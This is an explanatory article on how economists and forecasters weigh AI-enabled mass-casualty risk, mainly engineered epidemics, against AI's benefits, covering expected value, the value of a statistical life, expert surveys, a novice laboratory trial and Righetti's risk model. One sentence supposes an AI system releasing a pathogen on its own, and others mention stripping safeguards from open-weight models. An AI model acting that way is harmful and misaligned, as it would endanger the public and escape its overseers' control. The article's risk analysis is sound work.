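# Weighing the risk of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks against the benefits of AI progress

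## What is compared, and in what units

Advanced AI systems may help people cause a pandemic or a crippling cyberattack, but they may also speed up the discovery of medicines and raise incomes. Economists, forecasters and philosophers have tried to quantify both the risks and the benefits to work out whether new cures and higher incomes would outweigh a small added chance of mass death each year. The comparison is difficult because the gains are steady while the disasters are rare, and attacks on this scale have too few precedents to estimate their frequency by counting past cases.

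In late 2026, company leaders and legislators are debating whether to slow AI development, and developers already restrict some models because people might misuse them. Both measures give up some benefit to avoid some risk, even if no one calculates how much of each.

### Expected value, misuse and added risk

The usual tool is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills one million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, which is the average over a very long run, although nobody dies in most years. By this measure, a drug that reliably saves 10,000 lives a year exactly offsets the risk. Many people disagree, and think a 1% chance of a million deaths is worse than 10,000 certain deaths. Still, most of the quantitative work starts from expected value. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which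 compares the risk limits that leading AI companies have proposed, argues for using expected harm as the basic quantity for misuse risks.

Misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. It differs from harm that an AI system causes against its users' wishes, which researchers often call loss of control. If a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and attributes a quarter of that chance to misuse, their estimate of the misuse risk is 0.5%.

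Published figures often don't separate deliberate attacks from loss of control. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a survey question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and asked each for the most likely cause. At the models' default settings, 88% of answers named loss of control, and malicious use rounded to 0%. Kauk thinks the answers largely repeat what humans have written, which is a reason to doubt them as forecasts. If so, they also suggest that people who write about extinction from AI mostly mean loss of control, and a number from that debate does not belong in a calculation of bioterrorism risk.

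People could start epidemics before language models existed, so an assessment of AI should count only the risk it adds. Baseline risk is the probability of the harm without a given AI capability, and added risk is the probability with the capability minus that baseline. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% and the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, so the added risk is 1.2 percentage points. Expected value depends on this difference rather than on the fivefold increase, which sounds more alarming but would be the same if both risks were far smaller.

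The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that some stated event occurs. Until that event happens, the 1.2-point increase from 0.3% has to be multiplied by the event's own probability. If AI had a 50% chance of reaching that level, the added risk would be 0.6 points. A forecaster who assumes that AI passes the test may also picture a world of faster progress in general, with better laboratory tools and vaccines. Some of the gap between 0.3% and 1.5% may then reflect that wider picture rather than the effect of the capability.

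The measured increase in risk also depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers measure added risk, often called marginal risk, against different and shifting baselines. If ten successive models each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk compared with the one before, each release looks minor, but together they add a full percentage point. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) avoids this problem by fixing the baseline at the risk when no language models are used, which it estimates mainly from historical frequencies and case studies. It also notes that loss of control has no such baseline, because that risk cannot exist without AI.

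### Comparing courses of action

The decision is between courses of action, such as halting AI progress, slowing it, or continuing it with or without safeguards (measures that limit misuse without stopping development). Choosing between two of these courses depends on how their outcomes differ, not on the total risk or total benefit of AI. Anything that would happen under both can be left out of the comparison.

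When the Forecasting Research Institute's experts assumed that AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, their median forecast of the yearly epidemic risk rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies protect their models against users who try to get round restrictions, and that the law requires sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

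The epidemics in question kill at least 100,000 people, so each difference in annual risk implies a minimum number of expected deaths. Compared with no such AI, unprotected AI adds 0.95 percentage points, or at least 950 expected deaths a year, and protected AI adds 0.1 points, or at least 100. If the AI is taken as given and the only question is whether to adopt the safeguards, the relevant difference is 0.85 points, or at least 850 expected deaths avoided a year. These figures are rough because they are differences between medians. Citing the 950 figure to argue for halting AI assumes that the safeguards are unavailable or will fail.

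Benefits should be counted the same way. If AI would deliver a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, and a slower pace would deliver the same drug two years later, the delay leads to 20,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. A permanent halt might forgo every life the drug would ever save, unless researchers would have found it some other way. A halt would not reduce the risk of an attack to what it would be in a world without AI, because existing models would still give attackers whatever help they give now.

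### Why the median is not the expected value

Forecasting studies usually report the median answer, but calculating an expected value requires the mean, which can be very different. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. According to Kauk, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Multiplying a harm by the mean therefore gives a result more than three times as large as multiplying it by the median.

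Suppose five forecasters put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, and a reader has no reason to trust one above another. The reader should then give each a one-in-five chance of being right, which makes the reader's own probability the mean of the five answers, 2.32%. The median is 0.3%, and it would still be 0.3% if the last forecaster had answered 90%.

Researchers like medians because one careless answer cannot pull the result up, but a high answer with good reasons behind it has just as little effect. A reader who believes the high answers are careless can give them less weight and explain why. Taking the median has much the same effect without anyone having argued that those answers are careless.

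The gap also appears inside a single model. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that AI help for lone attackers might raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are medians of many simulation runs. Righetti's central inputs, a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths if one takes off, multiply to about 26,000. The 95th percentile of the simulated results is 305,000 deaths, so their mean is probably higher still. The report's headline figure of 12,000 added deaths a year is the difference between the two medians. It is good enough to show how the conversion into money works, but it is probably too low as an expected value.

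### Turning deaths into money

Some of the benefits and risks can be compared directly in lives. If AI-designed drugs saved 20,000 lives a year and AI-enabled attacks killed an expected 12,000 people a year, the net gain would be 8,000 lives a year. But many of the expected benefits of AI are increases in income, and a cyberattack can destroy billions of dollars without killing anyone. To add these to the lives saved and lost, analysts need an exchange rate between deaths and dollars.

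Governments put a money value on reducing the risk of death by using the value of a statistical life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay an average of $100 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. The group could then expect one fewer death and would pay $10 million in total, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, which is not the price of any particular person's life. Economists get the underlying figures by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require to take a dangerous job or how much they spend on smoke alarms.

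Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They consider a package of US government measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost under $400 billion and, they assume, cut the risk of such a disaster over a decade by 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, a disaster of that size kills any given American with a probability of at least 5/9, so the package lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 lives saved in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the official US range when they took their figures, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit arrives later than the cost, and get $646 billion, which is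 still more than the package costs, so it passes. This result depends heavily on the 0.1-point reduction, which is their own judgement. At 0.05 points, the same calculation gives $323 billion and the package fails.

Righetti's 12,000 added deaths a year can be converted to dollars in the same way. Righetti uses about $8.75 million per death, a 2022 figure from the US disaster agency FEMA, and gets roughly $100 billion a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models, treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, the same 12,000 deaths come to about $26 billion a year.

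Current official US values are higher than either. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central value as $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

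American estimates of the value of a statistical life reflect American incomes, but a pandemic kills people everywhere. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) calculate a world average for the World Health Organization. They start from the US value, which is about 156 times US income per person, and apply the same multiple to other countries. A country with an average income of 10,000 international dollars (a unit that adjusts for differences in prices) has a value of about 1.56 million. The population-weighted average for 2024 is 3.76 million international dollars.

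| Value per death | Source | Value of 12,000 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.2 million | Forecasting Research Institute | $26 billion |
| 3.76 million international dollars | Pega and colleagues | 45 billion international dollars |
| $8.75 million | Righetti | $105 billion |
| $14.1 million | Kearsley | $169 billion |
| $14.2 million | US Department of Transportation | $170 billion |

The deaths are the same in every row, but the totals differ by a factor of more than six. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, gives more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as examples of a catastrophic outcome. These thresholds are almost certainly not meant as an exchange rate, which would value a death at $100,000 and widen the spread further. A probability attached to "a million deaths or $100 billion" covers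 some events far milder than a million deaths, so it cannot be used as a forecast of deaths in an expected-value sum.

Placing a lower dollar value on each death favours faster AI development when the gains come as income. At $2.2 million per death, $100 billion of extra yearly income outweighs about 45,000 expected deaths a year. At $14.2 million, it outweighs about 7,000. The choice of value makes no difference when the benefits and risks are both measured in lives.

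The world average is based on country figures that value a death in a poor country less, because people there have less money to pay with. Pega and colleagues tell analysts to examine separately who gains and who loses. Applying the single average to every death at least avoids valuing victims differently by nationality. Spread over the world's population, 12,000 expected deaths a year add about 1.5 in a million to each person's annual risk of death, which at the world average is worth between five and six international dollars per person per year.

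Even when both harms and benefits are counted in lives, the comparison may need a finer unit, such as years of life. An epidemic can kill people in middle age, while a new drug may give an elderly patient a few more years. Kearsley accounts for this by dividing the value of a statistical life by the years a 40-year-old has left, discounted at 3% a year, which gives $611,000 per year of life. Five extra years for a 75-year-old patient are then worth about $3 million, compared with $14.1 million for preventing the death of a 40-year-old. The benefit estimated from a forecast that AI will "save" some number of lives could therefore be off by several times, depending on whether the forecast means preventing deaths in middle age or adding a few years in old age.

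Leaving out this conversion also has consequences, though some readers will find it distasteful or too uncertain to bother with. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop putting money values on certain health effects of ozone and small particles, citing uncertainty in the estimates. According to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026), the agency's analysis then gave those effects no monetary value while the agency was considering looser air pollution rules.

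## Survey estimates of the added pandemic risk

Putting a price on the deaths from an AI-enabled epidemic requires an estimate of how likely the epidemic is, and there is little historical evidence to base one on. Scientists still dispute the origins of Covid-19 and of the 1977 influenza pandemic, according to the book chapter *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, and data on deliberate attacks are even scarcer. A 2024 study by Ackerman and colleagues, cited in the chapter, found that most experts favoured a natural origin for Covid-19, but roughly 20% thought some other origin was more likely than not. Many in that 20% presumably think people have already caused an epidemic that killed millions, while experts in the majority may think this has never happened. The two groups would then start from very different baselines when estimating how much risk AI adds.

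*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that cybersecurity experts can base their estimates on decades of incident records, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have not occurred. Researchers therefore rely on elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from people or, more recently, from AI models. The people are usually subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a track record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions.

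### The 2025 study

The figures of 0.3% and 1.5% for the yearly epidemic risk come from a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, then the largest survey of expert views on AI and biological weapons. The institute recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Most held doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute recruited some of the experts from workshops on AI and biosecurity, whose attendees may worry about the subject more than other biologists do.

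Participants first forecast the risk of such an epidemic in 2028 without any assumption about AI. The institute then described thirteen capabilities that language models might have. For each one, participants forecast the 2028 risk again, assuming that an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 had confirmed the capability. One was matching top virologists on the troubleshooting test, and some of the others raised the median expert's forecast about as much. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

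Individual answers to such questions vary widely. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a follow-up survey for the institute that put nearly the same question to 77 experts and superforecasters and again got a median of 0.3%. A quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower and a quarter were 1% or higher, a 200-fold range. The mean must be at least about 0.33%, which is its value if every answer is at the bottom of its quarter. If the top quarter of answers averaged 5%, the mean would be at least 1.3%.

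The 0.3% in the 2025 study is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already includes the chance the expert gave to AI matching the virologists in time and is not strictly a baseline. If an expert put that chance at 10%, those cases contribute 0.15 percentage points (10% of 1.5%). The other 0.15 points come from the 90% of cases in which AI falls short, so the risk in those cases is about 0.17%, and the capability adds 1.33 points rather than 1.2. An expert who holds both figures cannot give the capability more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

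### A test that AI had already passed

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. Much of it covers tacit knowledge, which researchers usually pick up at the bench instead of from papers. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, considers the test more informative about real-world biological risk than several others for this reason. To meet the study's condition, AI had to match the best of five teams of virologists on it.

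The median respondent expected that to happen only after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. After the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared current models with the virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level in April 2025. AI had probably also met a second of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

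Now that o3 has passed the test, an expert who gave those two figures should, on the face of it, put the 2028 risk at 1.5%. But people who expected a pass in the 2030s presumably pictured the kind of system that would exist then. o3 was still weak at much else when it passed, so a pass may be a poorer sign of danger than they assumed. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than o3, which weakens this objection.

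A later survey suggests that forecasters did not simply raise their estimate to 1.5% once an AI had passed the test. Parry and colleagues ran the survey after the institute had published the o3 result, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. Their panel was different, and some members may not have heard about o3. Still, if experts generally believed that passing this test meant a yearly risk of 1.5%, the median should have risen.

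### How far safeguards would lower the risk

For the questions about safeguards, participants imagined that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. In the 50% scenario, safeguards lowered the estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. Safeguards had a similar effect in the 10% scenario.

Besides protected models and screened orders for genetic material, the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario requires companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary, with closed weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). This requirement matters because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to strip out its restrictions, and no later rule can recall the copies. Developers continue to release open-weight models, so the 0.4% forecast assumes stricter controls than those now in place. It also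 assumes that governments and companies adopt the measures, and is not an estimate of how likely they are to do so.

Experts gave a slightly higher risk if AI did well on a test (1.5%) than if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus (1.25%), although the second is much closer to an attack. The difference may be noise, given how few people answered. Participants may also have had a general sense of how much "dangerous AI" would raise the risk and applied it to whichever capability the question named. In that case, the study is better evidence that experts expect some increase than it is evidence about which capability would cause it.

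### Forecasts about a laboratory trial

A written test cannot show whether a novice could do laboratory work with a language model's help. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, tested this in a randomised controlled trial. It gave 153 novices the necessary materials, minimal instructions and eight weeks to complete three core tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use language models available in summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

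In the internet-only group, 6.6% (about five people) completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% (about four people) of the group with language models. The trial therefore cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it would probably have detected a large one.

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

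| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The evidence for this ordering is fairly weak, although Parry and colleagues consider the ordering robust. It held in a little over 75% of their random resamples of the data, and none of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant.

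The virologists mostly misjudged how well novices would do without AI. Their medians imply that language models would add 10 percentage points to the success rate, and the superforecasters' medians imply 8. The two groups therefore nearly agreed on the effect of AI, which is what matters for added risk, but the gain they expected did not appear.

Forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on a virology test, as the o3 result showed, and greatly overestimated how much it would help novices with lab work. Whether their risk estimates are too high or too low depends partly on which result is the better guide to what an attacker could do.

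Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 participants answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Participants cut their forecasts of novices' ability to make a complete virus by considerably more, which makes sense if most of them think an outbreak depends on much besides novices' skill. The answers also moved closer together, but this is weak evidence that they had become more accurate, because everyone had just seen the same result and each other's forecasts.

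### A fivefold uplift and a doubled risk

Parry and colleagues then asked participants to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.7% a year if 25% of the group with language models and 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, compared with 0.3% for a 5% success rate. It rose to 1.3% if half the group with language models succeeded.

These three answers lie close to a straight line. Each extra percentage point of novice success adds about 0.02 points to the yearly risk, and extending the line to zero success gives a risk of about 0.2%. So about two-thirds of the 0.3% would remain even if no novice could do the work. Skilled scientists and states could still cause an outbreak, and laboratory accidents would also count, because the survey's definition of "human-caused" includes accidental releases. This remaining risk would explain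 why five times as many successful novices only doubles the total.

It also means the 0.3% overstates the baseline for misuse alone. Subtracting it from a forecast that assumes an AI capability removes most of the accident risk, but perhaps not all of it, since novices who use AI to do more laboratory work could have more accidents.

Participants did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. After seeing the 2025 result, the median participant predicted a 7% success rate with language models if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Three-quarters put the 2030 figure at 15% or less. On the straight-line estimate, an 11% success rate would add about 0.12 percentage points to the yearly risk, a tenth of the 1.2 points from the 2025 study.

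The two numbers measure different things. The 0.12 points cover only novices with better laboratory skills, whereas an AI system that matches top virologists might also help people who already have some training. Parry and colleagues also point out that AI has tended to exceed forecasters' near-term expectations on written tests, and it could do the same in the laboratory. But using 1.2 points as the added risk today assumes that the first study's condition has been met in the sense its participants had in mind. The trial is some evidence that it had not been met in mid-2025.

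### The 2022 tournament

Both surveys stop at 2028. For later decades, the main source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their group and revised them. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated and revised their forecasts again, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. The organisers wanted to see whether participants could persuade one another across 59 questions.

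One question was whether a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, within a five-year period. The upper half of the table gives the median answers, and the lower half converts them into a yearly risk for each period.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| By 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| By 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Yearly risk to 2030 | 0.03% | 0.15% |
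| Yearly risk, 2031–2050 | 0.06% | 0.35% |
| Yearly risk, 2051–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The experts' medians imply a dangerous period of about two decades, after which the yearly risk falls to match the superforecasters' estimate. The median for each date may come from a different person, so few experts may have held exactly this view. But the groups disagree mostly about the years before 2050, when decisions about the pace of AI would have their first effects.

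Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, summarises the teams' recorded arguments. Most teams thought technology would make dangerous pathogens easier to create, and several forecasters thought defence would be harder than attack. They disagreed about how hard it is to engineer a pathogen that is lethal and contagious enough, and whether anyone would manage to use one. Many doubted that states or terrorist groups would have a motive, since they cannot aim an epidemic and have easier ways to kill. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want such a pathogen as a deterrent, and that a few groups might want to kill indiscriminately.

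The two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons, but very different estimates of the overall danger. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from pathogens by 2100 was 1.01%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. Alternatively, the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. Either explanation would make the experts' overall figures less reliable as a measure of the risk from misuse.

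The expert sample is another weakness. Only 14 participants counted as experts in biological risk, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey on extinction. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. The essay *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* concludes that nobody should base their views on this sample to any significant degree, and considers the 2025 study's sampling far less biased. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, written before the 2025 study, instead treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe.

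The criticism is persuasive about the experts but much less so about the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited in large numbers and for their forecasting record. However, they earned that record on short-range questions. Williams leaves open whether their skill carries over to forecasts for 2050 or 2100, and early checks on the tournament's near-term questions can provide only limited evidence of that.

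Williams also regrets that participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt and include that guess in a single estimate. The 2025 study avoids this problem by asking about safeguards separately, so its estimates are more useful for comparing courses of action, even though they extend only a few years ahead.

### Elicitations from 2026

More recent surveys mostly deal with broader categories of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, covers global catastrophes, smaller AI harms and cybercrime, but not pandemics specifically. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the five-year chance of catastrophe from "weapons and cyberattacks" above 10% even with mitigations, but that category combines biological attacks with other kinds of attack.

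AI models now make some of the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard launched in September, covers biological risk among other things. Every week, leading models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short rationale. The institute reports the median of four models' forecasts. AIRO's epidemic forecasts do not translate directly into expected deaths, because illness and economic damage also count towards each threshold.

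In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, which is a good reason to take such forecasts seriously. But a benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known, and nobody knows the true yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) summarises a workshop whose participants saw promise in AI models that simulate experts, because the models' estimates have correlated strongly with human ones. Human estimates of pandemic risk, however, differ by a factor of 200, so it is unclear which of them a model should match. The paper also lists calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, as an unresolved problem.

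### Deaths beyond the threshold

The 2025 study and its follow-up group together all epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, whether the toll is 100,001 or 100 million. The surveys therefore give only a minimum for expected deaths. For an added annual risk of 1.2 percentage points, that minimum is 1,200 deaths a year. With Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected toll is 30,000 a year.

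The tournament's forecast for a higher threshold suggests that the average death toll could be larger still. Suppose the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is 0.3%, and the superforecasters were right that the yearly risk of an engineered pathogen killing 80 million people is 0.03%. Then a tenth of these epidemics would kill at least 80 million, and the average toll would be at least 8 million. This result is very rough, because different people gave the two figures, three years apart. But a tenfold error in the death toll changes the expected harm as much as a tenfold error in the probability, and nearly all the questions in the recent surveys were about the probability.

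## Models that turn AI capability into expected deaths

Risk modelers split an outcome into steps, estimate each step and multiply the estimates together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, for example, separates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, each attempt's chance of success and the damage from each success. Suppose ten people each try once a year, with a one-in-1,000 chance of success and a million deaths if they succeed. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. A reader who thinks only two people would try can change that number alone and get 2,000. Readers can't adjust a survey estimate this way, because respondents give a single probability for an epidemic and readers can only guess how they reached it.

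Modellers can also put test results directly into a model. If a laboratory trial showed that AI doubled novices' success rate at one step, the modeller would double that rate and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The drawback is that the modeller has to put a number on every step, even where there is hardly any evidence. Righetti does this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses nearly the same formula but assigns no values to the frequency of biological attacks or the harm from each, so it doesn't estimate a death toll.

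### Six factors

Righetti models only attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model excludes states, larger groups and agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

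The model has six factors: how many people have the education and money, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share of those would get past practical obstacles and the police, what share would try in a given year, how often a release would lead to an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and others.

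The main AI scenario assumes that AI has passed two tests. In a laboratory trial, it raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. It also helped them write attack plans that a panel of judges considered satisfactory. The scenario includes no new safeguards. Arrows in the table mark the values that change in this scenario.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
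|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who get past obstacles and police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

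Without AI, 1% of the 20 million science graduates, or 200,000 people, could make a virus, and 26% of those, or 52,000, would also get past the obstacles. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, the yearly chance of an attack by a science graduate is about 0.16%. The same calculation gives 0.6% for the PhDs and 0.05% for the others. The total is about 0.8%, or one attack in roughly 120 years. A fifth of attacks cause an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.16%. With the AI values, an attack happens about once in 18 years and the yearly epidemic risk is 1.1%.

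Righetti's simulation gives almost the same probabilities and adds 90% ranges. The numbers below come from the PDF of the report and differ from those in the abstract on GovAI's website.

| | Without AI | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
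| Deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti assumes that biologists are the most likely to attempt an attack. Biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI and about a fifth with AI.

A further scenario adds an AI capability that helps attackers find a virus likely to spread as Covid-19 did. Righetti assumes a higher chance (30%) that a release causes an epidemic and a higher average death toll (10 million). The yearly risk of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, but deaths rise to about 50,000 a year (3,000–984,000), almost entirely because each epidemic kills more people.

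### Why the published death toll is lower than the product

Multiplying a 0.15% yearly chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000 because that figure is the median of 100,000 simulated results. Righetti gives each factor a range instead of a single value. For each result, a computer draws a value for each factor at random and multiplies them.

The 0.15% is also close to the middle of its range, but the 2.5 million is a mean, so the figure of 3,750 comes from multiplying a median by a mean. Righetti's range for deaths per epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, and the model mostly uses log-normal distributions, in which the median is the same multiple away from both ends of the range. The median here is 1 million, ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top. The mean is about 2.7 million because the few very deadly epidemics pull it up. Multiplying 0.15%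 by the median gives 1,500, much closer to the published 2,000.

Expected deaths are means, which can be estimated roughly from the published ranges. If the simulated death tolls are log-normal, their means are about four times their medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year in the main scenario, compared with the 12,000 in the report's abstract.

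The larger figure depends heavily on the most extreme runs, and a log-normal distribution has no upper limit on deaths. Righetti illustrates the effect with estimates of an epidemic's average death toll. Most lie between 1 million and 4.5 million, but they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are left out.

### What eleven reviewers estimated

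Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, which were somewhat lower than Righetti's. Their median yearly risk rose from 0.1% (0.01–1%) without AI to 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) in the main AI scenario, and their median death toll from 2,000 (100–68,000) to 8,000 (550–250,000).

The six experts' median estimate rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 deaths a year when AI helped with laboratory work and planning, but it reached 68,000, higher than Righetti's figure, when AI also helped find a virus. They apparently expect little harm from AI that helps novices reproduce known viruses and a great deal from AI that helps people find more dangerous ones. With only six experts, though, one or two different answers could change this pattern.

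The reviewers' broad agreement with Righetti is weaker support for his estimates than it looks. They had read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning before giving their own, which probably pulled their answers towards his. They also disagreed with each other so much that some of their 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey is a more independent check on Righetti's estimates, since its participants had not seen them. In the scenario Righetti considers most comparable, their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to about 2%, roughly double his figures. The survey also covered accidents, states and larger groups, which would explain higher estimates, but it counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, which should have lowered them.

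### How many people would try

Doubling any factor for all three groups doubles the result, so the most uncertain factors matter most. For science graduates, the top of Righetti's 90% range is four times the bottom for the number of people, seven times for getting past the obstacles, 40 times for laboratory ability and 100 times for the share who would try. The range for deaths per epidemic is also a hundredfold, but centuries of natural epidemics provide data on that, while nobody has comparable data on how many people would try to start an epidemic.

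Righetti therefore looks at comparable behaviour. Case records of people who sought biological weapons list about two people in 30 years who had a science degree and might have chosen a contagious agent, a rate of 0.01 per million people a year. Known plots to assassinate US presidents since the Second World War give a rate of about 0.1 per million. His estimate of 0.03 for science graduates is roughly the geometric mean of the two. Some survey participants gave rates as high as 100 per million, which he considers unreasonable.

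Public records probably miss many attempts. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the US this century, or one every three years. Some experts told him more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the public rate. If attempts to start epidemics are as under-reported, his rate for them is far too low.

The model multiplies the share of people who would try by everything else, so an error in that share changes the result proportionally. The AI in Righetti's main scenario adds about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic if the share is a tenth of his estimate for every group, and about 10 points if it is ten times his estimate.

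Righetti also assumes that science graduates and others become twice as likely to try once AI makes success more likely. Without this assumption, and with the values in the table, AI would add about 0.5 percentage points of risk instead of 1. Three of the reviewers considered raising the attempt rates but decided against it, and one called the change too speculative.

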